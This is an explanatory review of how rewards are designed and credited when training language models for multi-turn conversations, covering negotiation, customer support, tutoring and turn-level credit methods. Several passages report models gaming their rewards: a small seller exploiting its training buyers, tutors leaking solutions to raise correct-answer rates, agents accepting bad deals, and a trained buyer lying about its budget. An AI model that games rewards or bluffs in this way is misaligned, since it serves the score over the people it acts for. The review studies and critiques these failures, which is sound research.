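Most commercial deals involve more than a price. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to agree on contracts with seven to ten terms. They work at Fin AI Research, part of a company that sells customer-service software. Each side has private weights for the terms, and a contract's utility $\tilde{U}$ is its weighted score, rescaled so that the seller's worst possible contract is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. The reward is

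$$r = \left\{\begin{array}{ll}\tilde{U} & \text{with a deal}\\ -0.3 & \text{without one}\end{array}\right\} - 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{all}}} - 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\, n-9)}{3}$$

where $n_{\text{bad}}/n_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the seller's messages that the program couldn't read, and $n$ is the number of rounds, up to 12.

Suppose a seller puts 60% of the weight on price, 30% on the delivery date and 10% on the warranty. It agrees to a price halfway between its best and worst, its preferred delivery date and the worst warranty, for a utility of 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60. If the talks took 11 rounds and one of the seller's 11 messages was unreadable, penalties of 0.033 and 0.005 reduce the reward to 0.56. Talks that fail after 12 rounds score −0.35, which is lower than the score for even the worst contract, so this seller never has a reason to walk away.

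Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two GPT buyers. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives average scores, excluding the format and length penalties. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

| Seller's effective size | Untrained | Lower learning rate, 104 steps | Three times that rate, 56 steps |
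|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The last column shows that much of the small models' apparent difficulty in learning to negotiate came from the lower learning rate. The trained 12-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers, but it had already matched them before training. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once. On car sales, which they had kept out of training, only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero.

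Raising the rate to ten times the original increased the smallest model's average score as a seller by 0.050, but its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and fell slightly against Claude Sonnet 5. The training buyers were also GPT models, and Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller had learned to exploit them. The reward formula contained no learned reward model to exploit, but the buyers were also part of the training signal. In negotiations that failed, the seller repeated the same refusal to concede in every round. Over half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained stray fragments of code that the buyer could see.

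### When training favours any deal

The penalty for failing to agree matters most when walking away is the right decision. In Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, about a third of the bargaining situations had no price that suited both sides. They trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then negotiated with GPT-4.1 for this reward:

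$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first two reward readable and working commands. The third rewards consistency, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the model has already refused. $R_{\text{utility}}$ is the model's share of the available gain if there is a deal, and 0 otherwise.

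A buyer with a limit of $100 gets a utility score of 0 for walking away from a price of $110, and also 0 for paying it. A habit of saying yes therefore earns something when a good deal exists and costs nothing when none does. The three negotiation rewards differ most in how they score these cases:

| Result | Liu and colleagues | Tabacof and Joglekar | Bergemann and colleagues, utility term |
|---|---|---|---|
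| No deal | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Deal beyond the model's own limit | −1 | Cannot happen | 0 |
| Worst acceptable deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Imitation made the models more selective, and reinforcement learning undid most of the change. The table gives one example of each effect.

| Stage | 14B seller: deals closed when one was possible | 8B buyer: share of the gain per deal | 8B seller: sold below its limit when no good deal existed |
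|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.3% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 40.8% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 20.4% | 6.5% |

The first two columns show results against GPT-4.1, and the third shows results against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Bergemann and colleagues say the reward pushed the models towards closing deals, and they suggest adding an explicit penalty for bad ones.

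That explanation fits the sellers better than the buyer. After imitation, the 8-billion-parameter buyer closed about 70% of possible deals and took 40.8% of the gain in each, for an average utility of 0.28 per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, its share fell to 20.4%, so it would average 0.20 even if it closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the utility part of the buyer's reward. The other three terms were worth up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points, and the model may have given up utility to earn those, or the training may have worked badly. Penalizing bad deals wouldn't fix either problem.

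### Customer support, where every condition must hold

A support conversation can have several results at once. The customer may want a flight changed, a refund confirmed and a new booking number. τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, handles this by multiplying yes-or-no conditions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, used its rule to train an agent that talks to callers:

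$$R = \prod_{c} r_c, \qquad r_c \in \{0, 1\}$$

Each task uses some of five conditions:

- The company's database ends up as it would after the correct actions.
- The agent has given the customer every required piece of information.
- It has made the required changes with the right details.
- The customer's device is in the right state, for example with mobile data switched on.
- Certain statements about the conversation are true, such as that the agent confirmed the refund.

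If one condition fails, the product is zero. An agent that moves the flight correctly but never reads out the new booking number gets the same reward as one that cancels the wrong flight. One misheard character in an order number can also reduce the reward to zero.

The rule gives no credit for courtesy, clear explanations or a short call. If the conditions hold, an agent that is rude, asks for the same details three times and finishes on the 49th step scores 1, the same as a polite agent that finishes in eight steps. Taking longer doesn't lower the score until the limit of 50 steps, after which the score is zero.

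An all-or-nothing score also makes training difficult because in most groups of four conversations, all four score zero, as most replies do when a simulated customer almost always refuses. The model learns nothing from a group with tied scores, and Fan and colleagues found that it could learn from only 16% of their groups. Adding 0.1 for each successful database command and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one raised that share to 99.6%.

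The bonus doesn't seem to have encouraged pointless lookups, even though ten successful ones earn about as much reward as solving the task. Fan and colleagues tested the trained agent on τ-Voice, a separate voice version of the benchmark with different simulated callers and telephone-quality sound.

| Measure on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 24% | 53% |
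| Airline tasks solved | 24% | 62% |
| Retail tasks solved | 45% | 73% |
| Telecom tasks solved | 4% | 24% |
| Tasks with an unauthorized change | 23% | 10% |
| Average agent turns per task | 26 | 24 |

The agent also started asking callers to spell their names, although the reward didn't mention spelling. These gains came from the combined reward, not from the τ²-bench rule alone. τ-Voice uses the same set of tasks as τ²-bench, so the agent may have learned which changes particular tasks tend to need, even though every conversation was new. The results don't show whether callers would have enjoyed the experience more.

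### Tutoring and the next correct answer

In tutoring, the desired result is that the student learns, which a program can't read from the end of a conversation. Researchers use something nearby. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* scores each candidate tutor reply by

$$s = \lambda\, y + (1 - \lambda)\, r$$

where $y$ is the predicted chance that the student answers the next question correctly, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the reply against a list of teaching principles, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The principles include finding the student's mistake, giving hints and not revealing the final answer.

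Suppose an easy question has $y = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, while a useful hint has $y = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0.70 and 0.75. The team used only preference pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so they would drop this one. With $\lambda = 1$, the easy question would clearly win. The teaching score is meant to discourage asking easier questions just to get correct answers.

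The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on such pairs with DPO. DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 47% to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the dataset. The trained model's overall teaching score was 9.37 out of 10, almost equal to GPT-4o's 9.40.

But the same prediction model produced both the training scores and the test result. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, it ranks the correct one as more likely only about 76% of the time, so a tutor could exploit its frequent mistakes. GPT-3.5 also played the students in the original dialogues. The researchers name the lack of real students as their most significant limitation.

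Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, scored entire tutoring conversations instead. A simulated student discusses a maths problem with the tutor and then attempts it several times. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts. LLM judges check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If every judgment is favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 and there is no penalty. Otherwise it is 0, and the tutor loses $\lambda$ points.

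For example, a student might answer correctly in six of eight attempts after one tutor reveals the answer, but in three of eight after another tutor gives only hints. Without a penalty for revealing the answer, the first tutor earns the higher reward, 0.75 versus 0.375. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.25, below the second's.

Varying $\lambda$ had a large effect on the 7-billion-parameter tutor. The middle column shows how much more often the student solved the problem after the conversation than before it.

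| Tutor | Rise in solve rate, percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Training on correct answers alone taught the tutor to give them away. With a moderate penalty for this, the tutor kept most of the improvement and gave away fewer solutions than before training. A model other than the training judge checked for leaked solutions, which makes this result more convincing than the predicted 65% in the other experiment.

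Even so, the simulated student is a fixed Llama model and doesn't learn anything lasting. It attempts the same problem with the whole conversation in its context, so the reward measures whether the conversation contains enough help to solve that problem. A real student may follow every hint and still fail a similar question the next day.

Only studies with real students can measure that kind of learning. The paper on the next-answer reward cites early studies in which chatbots improved learning and others in which students came to depend on them and learned less. Randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 also had mixed results. A trial can test students later, on new questions and without the tutor. Neither training reward includes such a test or accounts for whether students would keep using a tutor that withholds answers.

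### An exact score for the wrong thing

A formula can also give the wrong reward even when it measures the result correctly. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated users. They scored the task result separately from the needs each user expressed during the conversation. The study tested models rather than training them, but developers train on task scores of this kind.

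In the travel tasks, the reward requires the assistant to record a choice, such as a particular rental car. Three conversations show how this can go wrong:

| Model | What the assistant did | Task reward | Score for the user's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Postponed the choice, as the user wanted | Zero | Full |
| Gemini 3.7 | Recorded a car that the user had asked to keep provisional | Full | Zero |
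| Kimi K3 | Asked for confirmation, then recorded the choice | Full | Full |

Training on the task reward would favour Gemini's behaviour over Luna's. Kimi's conversation shows that the two scores don't have to conflict, but the task reward doesn't encourage a model to ask before it commits. Deng and colleagues left travel out of their average task score because putting off the choice may be better for the user.

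Their maths tasks had a similar gap. Some simulated students wanted a hint first, and others wanted a demonstration. The tutor's average score for respecting that preference was 75 out of 100 with students who wanted a hint and 87 with those who wanted a demonstration, and the gap remained when every conversation reached the correct answer. A reward for correct answers wouldn't distinguish a tutor who let the student try from one who did the work.

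The needs scores also have weaknesses, because they depend on LLM judges, which sometimes favour models from their own family. GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading, and GPT models took the first four places for meeting users' needs, so that ranking is less reliable than the disagreements within individual conversations.

### Whose gain the reward counts

None of the negotiation rewards includes the other side's result. When only the price is negotiated, every dollar the trained buyer saves comes from the seller. Contracts with several terms can benefit both sides, for example if a seller offers faster delivery, which costs it little, in return for a higher price. Tabacof and Joglekar measured how much of their sellers' improvement came from such trades, using the negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training.

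| Seller and learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion parameters, lower rate | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion, lower rate | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion, lower rate | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion, tripled rate | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, tripled rate | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the lower rate, the two larger sellers took about nine tenths of their gain from the buyer. At the tripled rate, they took about half of it from the buyer and also found contracts that were better overall. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine how much of a seller's gain comes from the buyer. A developer who tracked only the seller's score would have seen almost no difference between the two 31-billion-parameter models.

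Rewarding the sum of both sides' gains would remove the incentive to gain at the other side's expense, but it wouldn't teach a model to haggle. When only the price is open, the buyer gains $B - P$ and the seller gains $P - C$. The sum is $B - C$ whatever the price, so the model would learn only to close worthwhile deals. That might suit a marketplace that serves both parties, but not a customer who wants an agent to get a good price.

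The negotiation rewards also don't measure honesty. In the cologne example, the trained buyer offered $30 and said it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The untrained buyer had told the seller its true maximum and paid all of it. Bluffing is common in human haggling, and the seller had also claimed that it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. But any other lie that lowered the price by as much would earn the same reward. Collecting ratings after the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did with shoppers, wouldn't penalize the bluff either, because the cologne seller never learns the buyer's budget.

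Customer-support rewards mostly serve the company whose rules define success. Under the τ²-bench rule, an agent that gives an insistent caller a refund the policy forbids scores 0. This protects the company from persistent callers and spares other customers the cost, but a caller who is refused may leave unhappy even when the conversation scores 1. In PersonaChatBench's customer-service tasks, users who doubted themselves and wanted a fact checked had the highest average task score of any group, 79 out of 100, but the lowest score for having their needs met, 37. The assistants had usually completed the request without checking the fact that worried the user.

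## Methods that turn one score for a conversation into scores for its turns

An outcome such as a sale price or a solved task gives a conversation one score at the end, and GRPO applies that score to every message the model wrote. In a successful support call, a reply that confused the caller gets the same credit as the reply that found the missing order. These errors partly cancel out over many calls, but training might need fewer calls if each turn had its own score. Several methods try to derive turn scores from the conversation's score.

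### One total, many divisions

Suppose a user rates a four-turn conversation 8 out of 10, and the turn scores have to add up to 8. The scores could be 2, 2, 2, 2, but they could also be 0, 0, 8, 0 or 5, −3, 4, 2. A choice between two conversations gives even less information about the turn scores, because it depends only on the difference between the conversations' totals.

More conversations help determine the scores of individual turns if the same kind of reply has the same score wherever it occurs. If a greeting and a clarifying question together score 5, and two greetings score 2, then a greeting is worth 1 and a question 4. But if every conversation contained exactly one of each, no amount of data could separate their scores. The assumption that a kind of reply has the same score everywhere is also doubtful, since a question that helps at the second turn may annoy the user at the ninth.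 Without that assumption, a model could give the last turn the whole score and every other turn zero, and still have the right total for every conversation.

A turn's contribution therefore needs a definition that doesn't rely on the total. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a training method for agents that use tools, split a conversation's score $R$, measured against the average $\bar{R}$, into three parts:

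$$R - \bar{R} = (V_k - \bar{R}) + (Q_k - V_k) + (R - Q_k)$$

$V_k$ is the expected score just before reply $k$, and $Q_k$ is the expected score just after it. The middle term, called the advantage, is the reply's own contribution. The other two come from what happened before the reply and from luck afterwards.

For example, suppose half of all support calls succeed. One caller has every document ready, which raises the chance of success to 80%. The assistant's next reply confuses the caller and lowers it to 70%, but the call succeeds anyway, so it scores 1, which is 0.5 above average. Of that 0.5, the earlier turns contributed 0.3, the reply −0.1 and later luck 0.3. Training on the whole-conversation score would make the confusing reply more likely.

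### Fitting turn scores to the total

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, lasting 31 minutes on average. Participants rated afterwards how positive or negative they had felt. A small language model read the transcript and scored each remark, and the researchers trained it to make the scores add up to the rating by minimizing the squared error

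$$\Big(R - \sum_{t} r(x_t, y_t)\Big)^2$$

where $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the score for remark $y_t$ after the conversation so far, $x_t$. These conversations have about 160 turns, so scoring every turn at every training step would be expensive. A technique called randomized return decomposition scores a random sample and scales up the result. If 32 of 160 turns add up to 15, the estimated total is 75.

The fitted totals had a mean squared error of 172, compared with 245 for always predicting the average rating, so they explained about 30% of the variation in ratings. But the scores barely varied from turn to turn. Remarks that the listener met with a pleased expression scored only 0.007 higher on average than other remarks.

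To make the turn scores vary more, Lee and colleagues added a second loss that pulled them towards labels of the listener's facial expression. A program labelled the expression after each remark as positive (1) or not (0). The combined method, GELI, still uses only text once trained. The score gap between remarks with and without a pleased reaction grew to 0.063, and the error in the total rose slightly, to 177. The second loss directly trains the model to widen this gap, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the scores are right.

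The team then trained Llama 2 with each version of the reward, and 300 crowdworkers marked which models' replies met various descriptions. They marked the original Llama as a chatbot they would use again in 28% of cases. The figure was 11% after training on the fitted totals alone, 26% with facial expressions alone and 42% with GELI, which combines the two. However, each version had only one training run.

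The method was designed to learn from whole conversations, but the crowdworkers judged only single replies to recorded conversations, and nobody talked to the trained models. The replies that people had given in the recordings scored only 17% on the same question, probably because much real speech consists of remarks like "Uh huh. Yeah."

### Asking a language model to divide the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the fitting procedure with a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini receives a transcript from the same video collection and the listener's final rating, and must give each of the speaker's remarks a positive, negative or zero score so that the scores add up to the rating. In a second version, the transcript also describes the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods and facial expressions. A small text-only reward model then learns to reproduce these scores.

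The behavioural cues can change a score's sign. In one conversation, a speaker asked the other whether they had finished college. Based on the words alone, the question received a neutral or slightly positive score because it showed interest. When the cues were included, its score was negative, possibly because the listener looked uncomfortable.

Crowdworkers compared replies by Llama 2 models trained on the different rewards, using the video conversations and ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations between people. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each description.

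| Reward used in training | Video chats: would use again | Video chats: sensible | Emotional support: would use again | Emotional support: sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 16 | 94 | 17 | 92 |
| Fitted totals alone | 2 | 69 | 12 | 62 |
| GELI | 23 | 87 | 31 | 92 |
| o3-mini, words only | 20 | 94 | 31 | 83 |
| o3-mini, words and cues | 21 | 95 | 40 | 77 |

On the video conversations, the prompt did about as well as GELI and needed no hand-designed rule for interpreting faces. In emotional support, the version with cues was the most popular, but its replies made sense less often than the original model's. A reward based on how pleased listeners felt may favour warmth over relevance. These results again come from single training runs and ratings of single replies.

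The paper also reports that the reward model's turn scores predicted the final ratings with a mean squared error of about 25. This would mean the scores explain roughly 90% of the variation in how people felt after half an hour of talk, which is hard to believe of a small model that reads only the words of a conversation it wasn't trained on. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the model divides each rating correctly among the turns. The researchers acknowledge that small changes to the prompt can change the turn scores considerably.

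### Crediting the change in the expected result

Another approach, which *TRACE* uses, credits each turn with the change in the conversation's predicted score. If the prediction starts at 5 and then goes to 6, 3, 7 and 8, the four turns get +1, −3, +4 and +1. These add up to 3, the total change. No turn gets credit for the first 5 points, because the prediction was already 5 before the assistant had written anything.

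A turn that leaves the prediction unchanged gets no reward, so an assistant can't increase its reward by adding pleasantries. Under SpeechGym's bonus for database commands, an assistant could increase its reward by adding lookups.

The change after a turn also includes the user's reaction. The −3 might come from a careless reply, or from a user who has just remembered that the deadline is today. If the predictions are accurate, the change averaged over possible user reactions equals the advantage in the support-call example. Accurate predictions are hard to learn. Lee and colleagues tried RUDDER, a 2019 method based on changes in a learned prediction, on the video conversations, and its totals had an error of 286, which is worse than always predicting the average.

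*TRACE* avoids learning a predictor by using tasks with a short, known answer. After each step of a search, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript, and the program checks how probable that model finds the correct answer. The remaining gap, $d_k$, is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, and the credit for the next step is

$$c_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

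A step that halves the gap earns 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged earns 0. If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and falls to 1, the credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. Their sum is $\ln(4/1) = 1.39$, and it stays the same however many useless steps the agent inserts.

In one search for the venue of a boxing match, opening a match report scored 5.86, and looking for confirmation on the same page scored 0.00. In another search, the agent already had good evidence for the right answer. It then searched an incomplete page for a surname, found nothing and took this as proof that the person wasn't involved. It lost 4.05 for this.

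The version used in training loses some of this protection. A search may help only once the agent opens one of the results, so each step also receives a share of the progress made in the next two. With the published weights, a useless step immediately before a decisive one receives 80% as much of this credit as the decisive step. The researchers acknowledge that the exact guarantee covers only the one-step version.

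Adding turn credit to the final reward raised accuracy on a set of hard search questions from 30.0% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Before training, the models scored 7.2% and 8.4%, so the final reward alone produced most of the improvement. Giving turn credit too much weight, or spreading it over too many later steps, removed much or all of its benefit.

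Conversations with an assistant seldom have a short, known answer. A worried user may need several things from a reply, so the probability of one reference answer would measure progress poorly. The researchers list long and open-ended outputs as a limitation of their method.

### Turn scores learned during training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, obtain turn scores by comparing two language models. Both start as copies of the policy, but one stays frozen while the other learns from the results of conversations. The score for turn $k$ is

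$$r_k = \beta \sum_{j} \ln\frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_{k,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,j})}$$

where $y_{k,j}$ is the $j$th token of the reply, $\pi_{\phi}$ is the learning model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen one. If the learning model finds a clarifying question three times as probable as the frozen one does, the question scores $\beta \ln 3$, or about $1.1\beta$. The program adds up the scores for all turns, converts the total into a predicted result with the logistic function, and adjusts the learning model until its predictions match the real results.

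This loss also depends only on the total, so how the total is divided among turns depends on how the language model generalizes from one conversation to another. In theory, the running total approximates the expected result, which would make each turn's score a kind of value change, but this isn't guaranteed for a model trained on limited data.

The method, called ITPO, has a normalized version that converts the scores into positive shares of the final result. With scores of 1, 0 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%, so a result of 0.8 gives the turns 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. This keeps the size of the rewards stable. But when a conversation's result is zero, every turn gets zero, so a good reply gets no more credit than the mistake that caused the failure.

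Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks with a simulated user: maths problems that a student describes incompletely, documents like those in the CollabLLM experiments, and medical consultations. The table compares ways of assigning credit to turns, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, which is closely related to GRPO.

| Credit for each turn | Maths problems solved | Document similarity (BLEU) | Medical score |
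|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| The whole conversation's score | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| A random share of the score | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A share chosen by an LLM judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalized | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The random shares, which serve as a control, worked about as well as giving every turn the whole score, so a trained policy can improve even when its turn scores are meaningless. ITPO without normalization did no better than random shares in maths, but both it and the LLM judge did much better than random shares on documents, which suggests that dividing the score sensibly helps there.

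The normalized version raised the share of maths problems solved by 3.4 percentage points over training on the whole conversation's score. The 34% improvement the paper reports is in a combined score that penalizes length, and slightly more than half of that gain came from using fewer tokens.

### A critic that has seen the solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic, the model that scores turns during training, information that the assistant doesn't have. In the paper's programming task, an assistant has up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated colleague wants and write a Python function. The critic can read the reference solution, but the assistant can't. This gives the critic an advantage like that of a human supervisor who knows the answer and can often see that a question is heading in the right direction before the student can.

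The critic learns from pairs of finished conversations about the same task. It scores every reply, and the researchers apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the two totals:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(x_t^{+}, y_t^{+}, c) - \beta\sum_t A(x_t^{-}, y_t^{-}, c)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the reference solution, $A$ is the critic's score for a reply, and the plus and minus signs mark the conversations with the better and the worse result. For each turn in the recorded conversations, the assistant then writes 16 candidate replies. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the assistant to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half.

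The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, and the training data contained 15,000 programming conversations. In a second task, the assistant designed web pages, and the researchers compared its pages with GPT-4o's by how closely each resembled the desired page.

| Method | Programs passing all ten tests | Web pages better than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
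| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% | – |

The test had 1,000 programming tasks, so the six-point lead over DPO is unlikely to be chance. But when the critic couldn't see the reference solution, scoring each turn was no better than using DPO on whole conversations. The lead therefore comes from the critic's access to that solution rather than from the division into turns, and no such solution exists when someone asks for help with a difficult decision.

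Zhou and colleagues' critic scores a reply by averaging the log-probability ratios over its tokens. When they summed the ratios instead, the trained assistant wrote shorter and shorter replies and solved only 3.6% of the tasks. A critic that predicted the chance of success, as in value-difference methods, was worse than the averaging critic at picking good replies.

### Checking a turn's score

The most accurate way to estimate a turn's contribution is to return to the point just before it and try other replies. Li and colleagues do this with tool-using agents. They restore the saved state of the environment, have the model write several alternative replies, and finish the task from each. The alternatives share the same history, so differences in their average results come from the replies.

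A simulated user, unlike a real person, can restart a conversation from any turn, as in CollabLLM and REFUEL. Turn scores could therefore be checked by running many continuations from each turn, though this would take a lot of computation. When about half of the conversations succeed, estimating the chance of success from one turn with a standard error of about five percentage points takes 100 continuations, so a ten-turn conversation would need about 1,000. The estimates would be correct only for the simulator and policy used.

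Wang and colleagues had three experts agree on the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, then checked how often ITPO picked the same turns. ITPO matched the experts on 47 of the 64 turns, its normalized version on 48, and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 58. Choosing at random would match 16 on average.

This is good evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary. But the experts judged the quality of each reply, which may differ from its effect on the result. It would also be useful to know how often a simple rule, such as always choosing the first turn as the best, matches the experts' judgments, because the first turn ranked highest from the 20th training step onwards in the paper's main maths example.

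The team also tracked ITPO's scores on 400 fixed conversations throughout training. The ranking of turns settled early, whereas scores for individual tokens settled much later. The two versions of ITPO also ranked turns similarly, although they came from separate training runs. The size of the total score relative to the real result kept changing, which is why the normalized version rescales the total.

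A stable ranking can still be wrong. A method that gave every turn the same score would be perfectly stable, and so would a consistent bias toward the first reply. The two versions also share a starting model and a loss, so they could make the same mistakes.

### The same rewards, credited differently

Emotional support offers a fairly direct test of whether turn scores produce better conversations than the same information in a single total. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen models with a simulated user. Three coordinates represent the user's unmet needs for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act, and an LLM judge updates them after each reply. Their distance from zero measures how much support the user still needs, and the reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance.

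Suppose the assistant asks a gentle question, and the distance stays at 5. The user opens up, and the next reply reduces the distance to 3. The question's immediate reward is 0, but MICA also counts later rewards, discounted by 5% per turn. The question's return is therefore 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

MICA compares each turn's return with the returns at the same turn in three other conversations that began with the same prompt. It also compares each turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards for all turns in all four conversations, then averages the two results. The baselines in the table use the same judge and number of simulated conversations as MICA. Scores are on EMPA, the emotional-support benchmark that the training environment comes from. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

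| Model | Untrained | GRPO on the total | REINFORCE++ on the total | REINFORCE++ on immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Models trained with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, scored higher when it used each turn's reward instead of the total. All four models improved, by 3 to 19 points. MICA added another 5 to 8 points. That further gain may come partly from comparing replies within a group rather than across a whole training batch, but the gain of 3 to 19 points comes from turn-level credit.

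A reply's return still reflects earlier turns as well as the reply's own contribution. By the tenth turn, one simulated user may be nearly content while another is as distressed as at the start. The first user's mood can't improve much, so a good reply to that user can have a lower return than an average reply to the second. Earlier turns distorted the support-call example in the same way.

Training with two other LLM judges changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the results don't depend on one judge's quirks. Gains on two tests outside the training environment were much smaller, about 1 to 5 points, and no real users took part.

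MICA also has an advantage over the other methods because its judge gives a score after every reply. Zhang and colleagues name this need for constant feedback as a key limitation. Their experiment supports using turn scores when good ones are available, but it doesn't test whether a method can recover them from a single rating at the end of the conversation.

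## Benchmark tests of reward models on long conversations

Dividing a conversation's score among its turns helps only if the score is right. In many of the experiments above, the score came from a reward model or an LLM judge. Benchmarks measure how often these models choose correctly.

Judging the last reply to a long history is a different task from judging a whole conversation. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start and asks for dessert recipes ten turns later. A judge comparing two replies to that request has to find the allergy in the history and check both replies against it. Comparing two finished conversations is harder, because one assistant may have suggested an almond cake and corrected itself in the next turn, while the other never made the mistake but took twice as long. The judge has to notice these differences and decide how much each one matters. Most benchmarks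 test judgments of the last reply, and some that sound relevant contain no conversations.

### Long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which has 1,900 items and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Its seven tasks are answering questions about documents, summarizing, citing sources, learning from examples in the prompt, safety, code and maths. In 1,000 items the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four answers. The correct labels mostly come from automatic measures, such as a summary's word overlap with a reference. Many of the worse answers come from a model that was given the document with relevant passages missing.

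To isolate the effect of length, the team tested four models on 150 pairs at each of seven lengths, once with questions about a single document and once with synthetic reasoning problems. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the models did well. At 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 English words, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The full set of pairs gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of correct choices at four of the lengths.

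| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after LongRM training | 65.4 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

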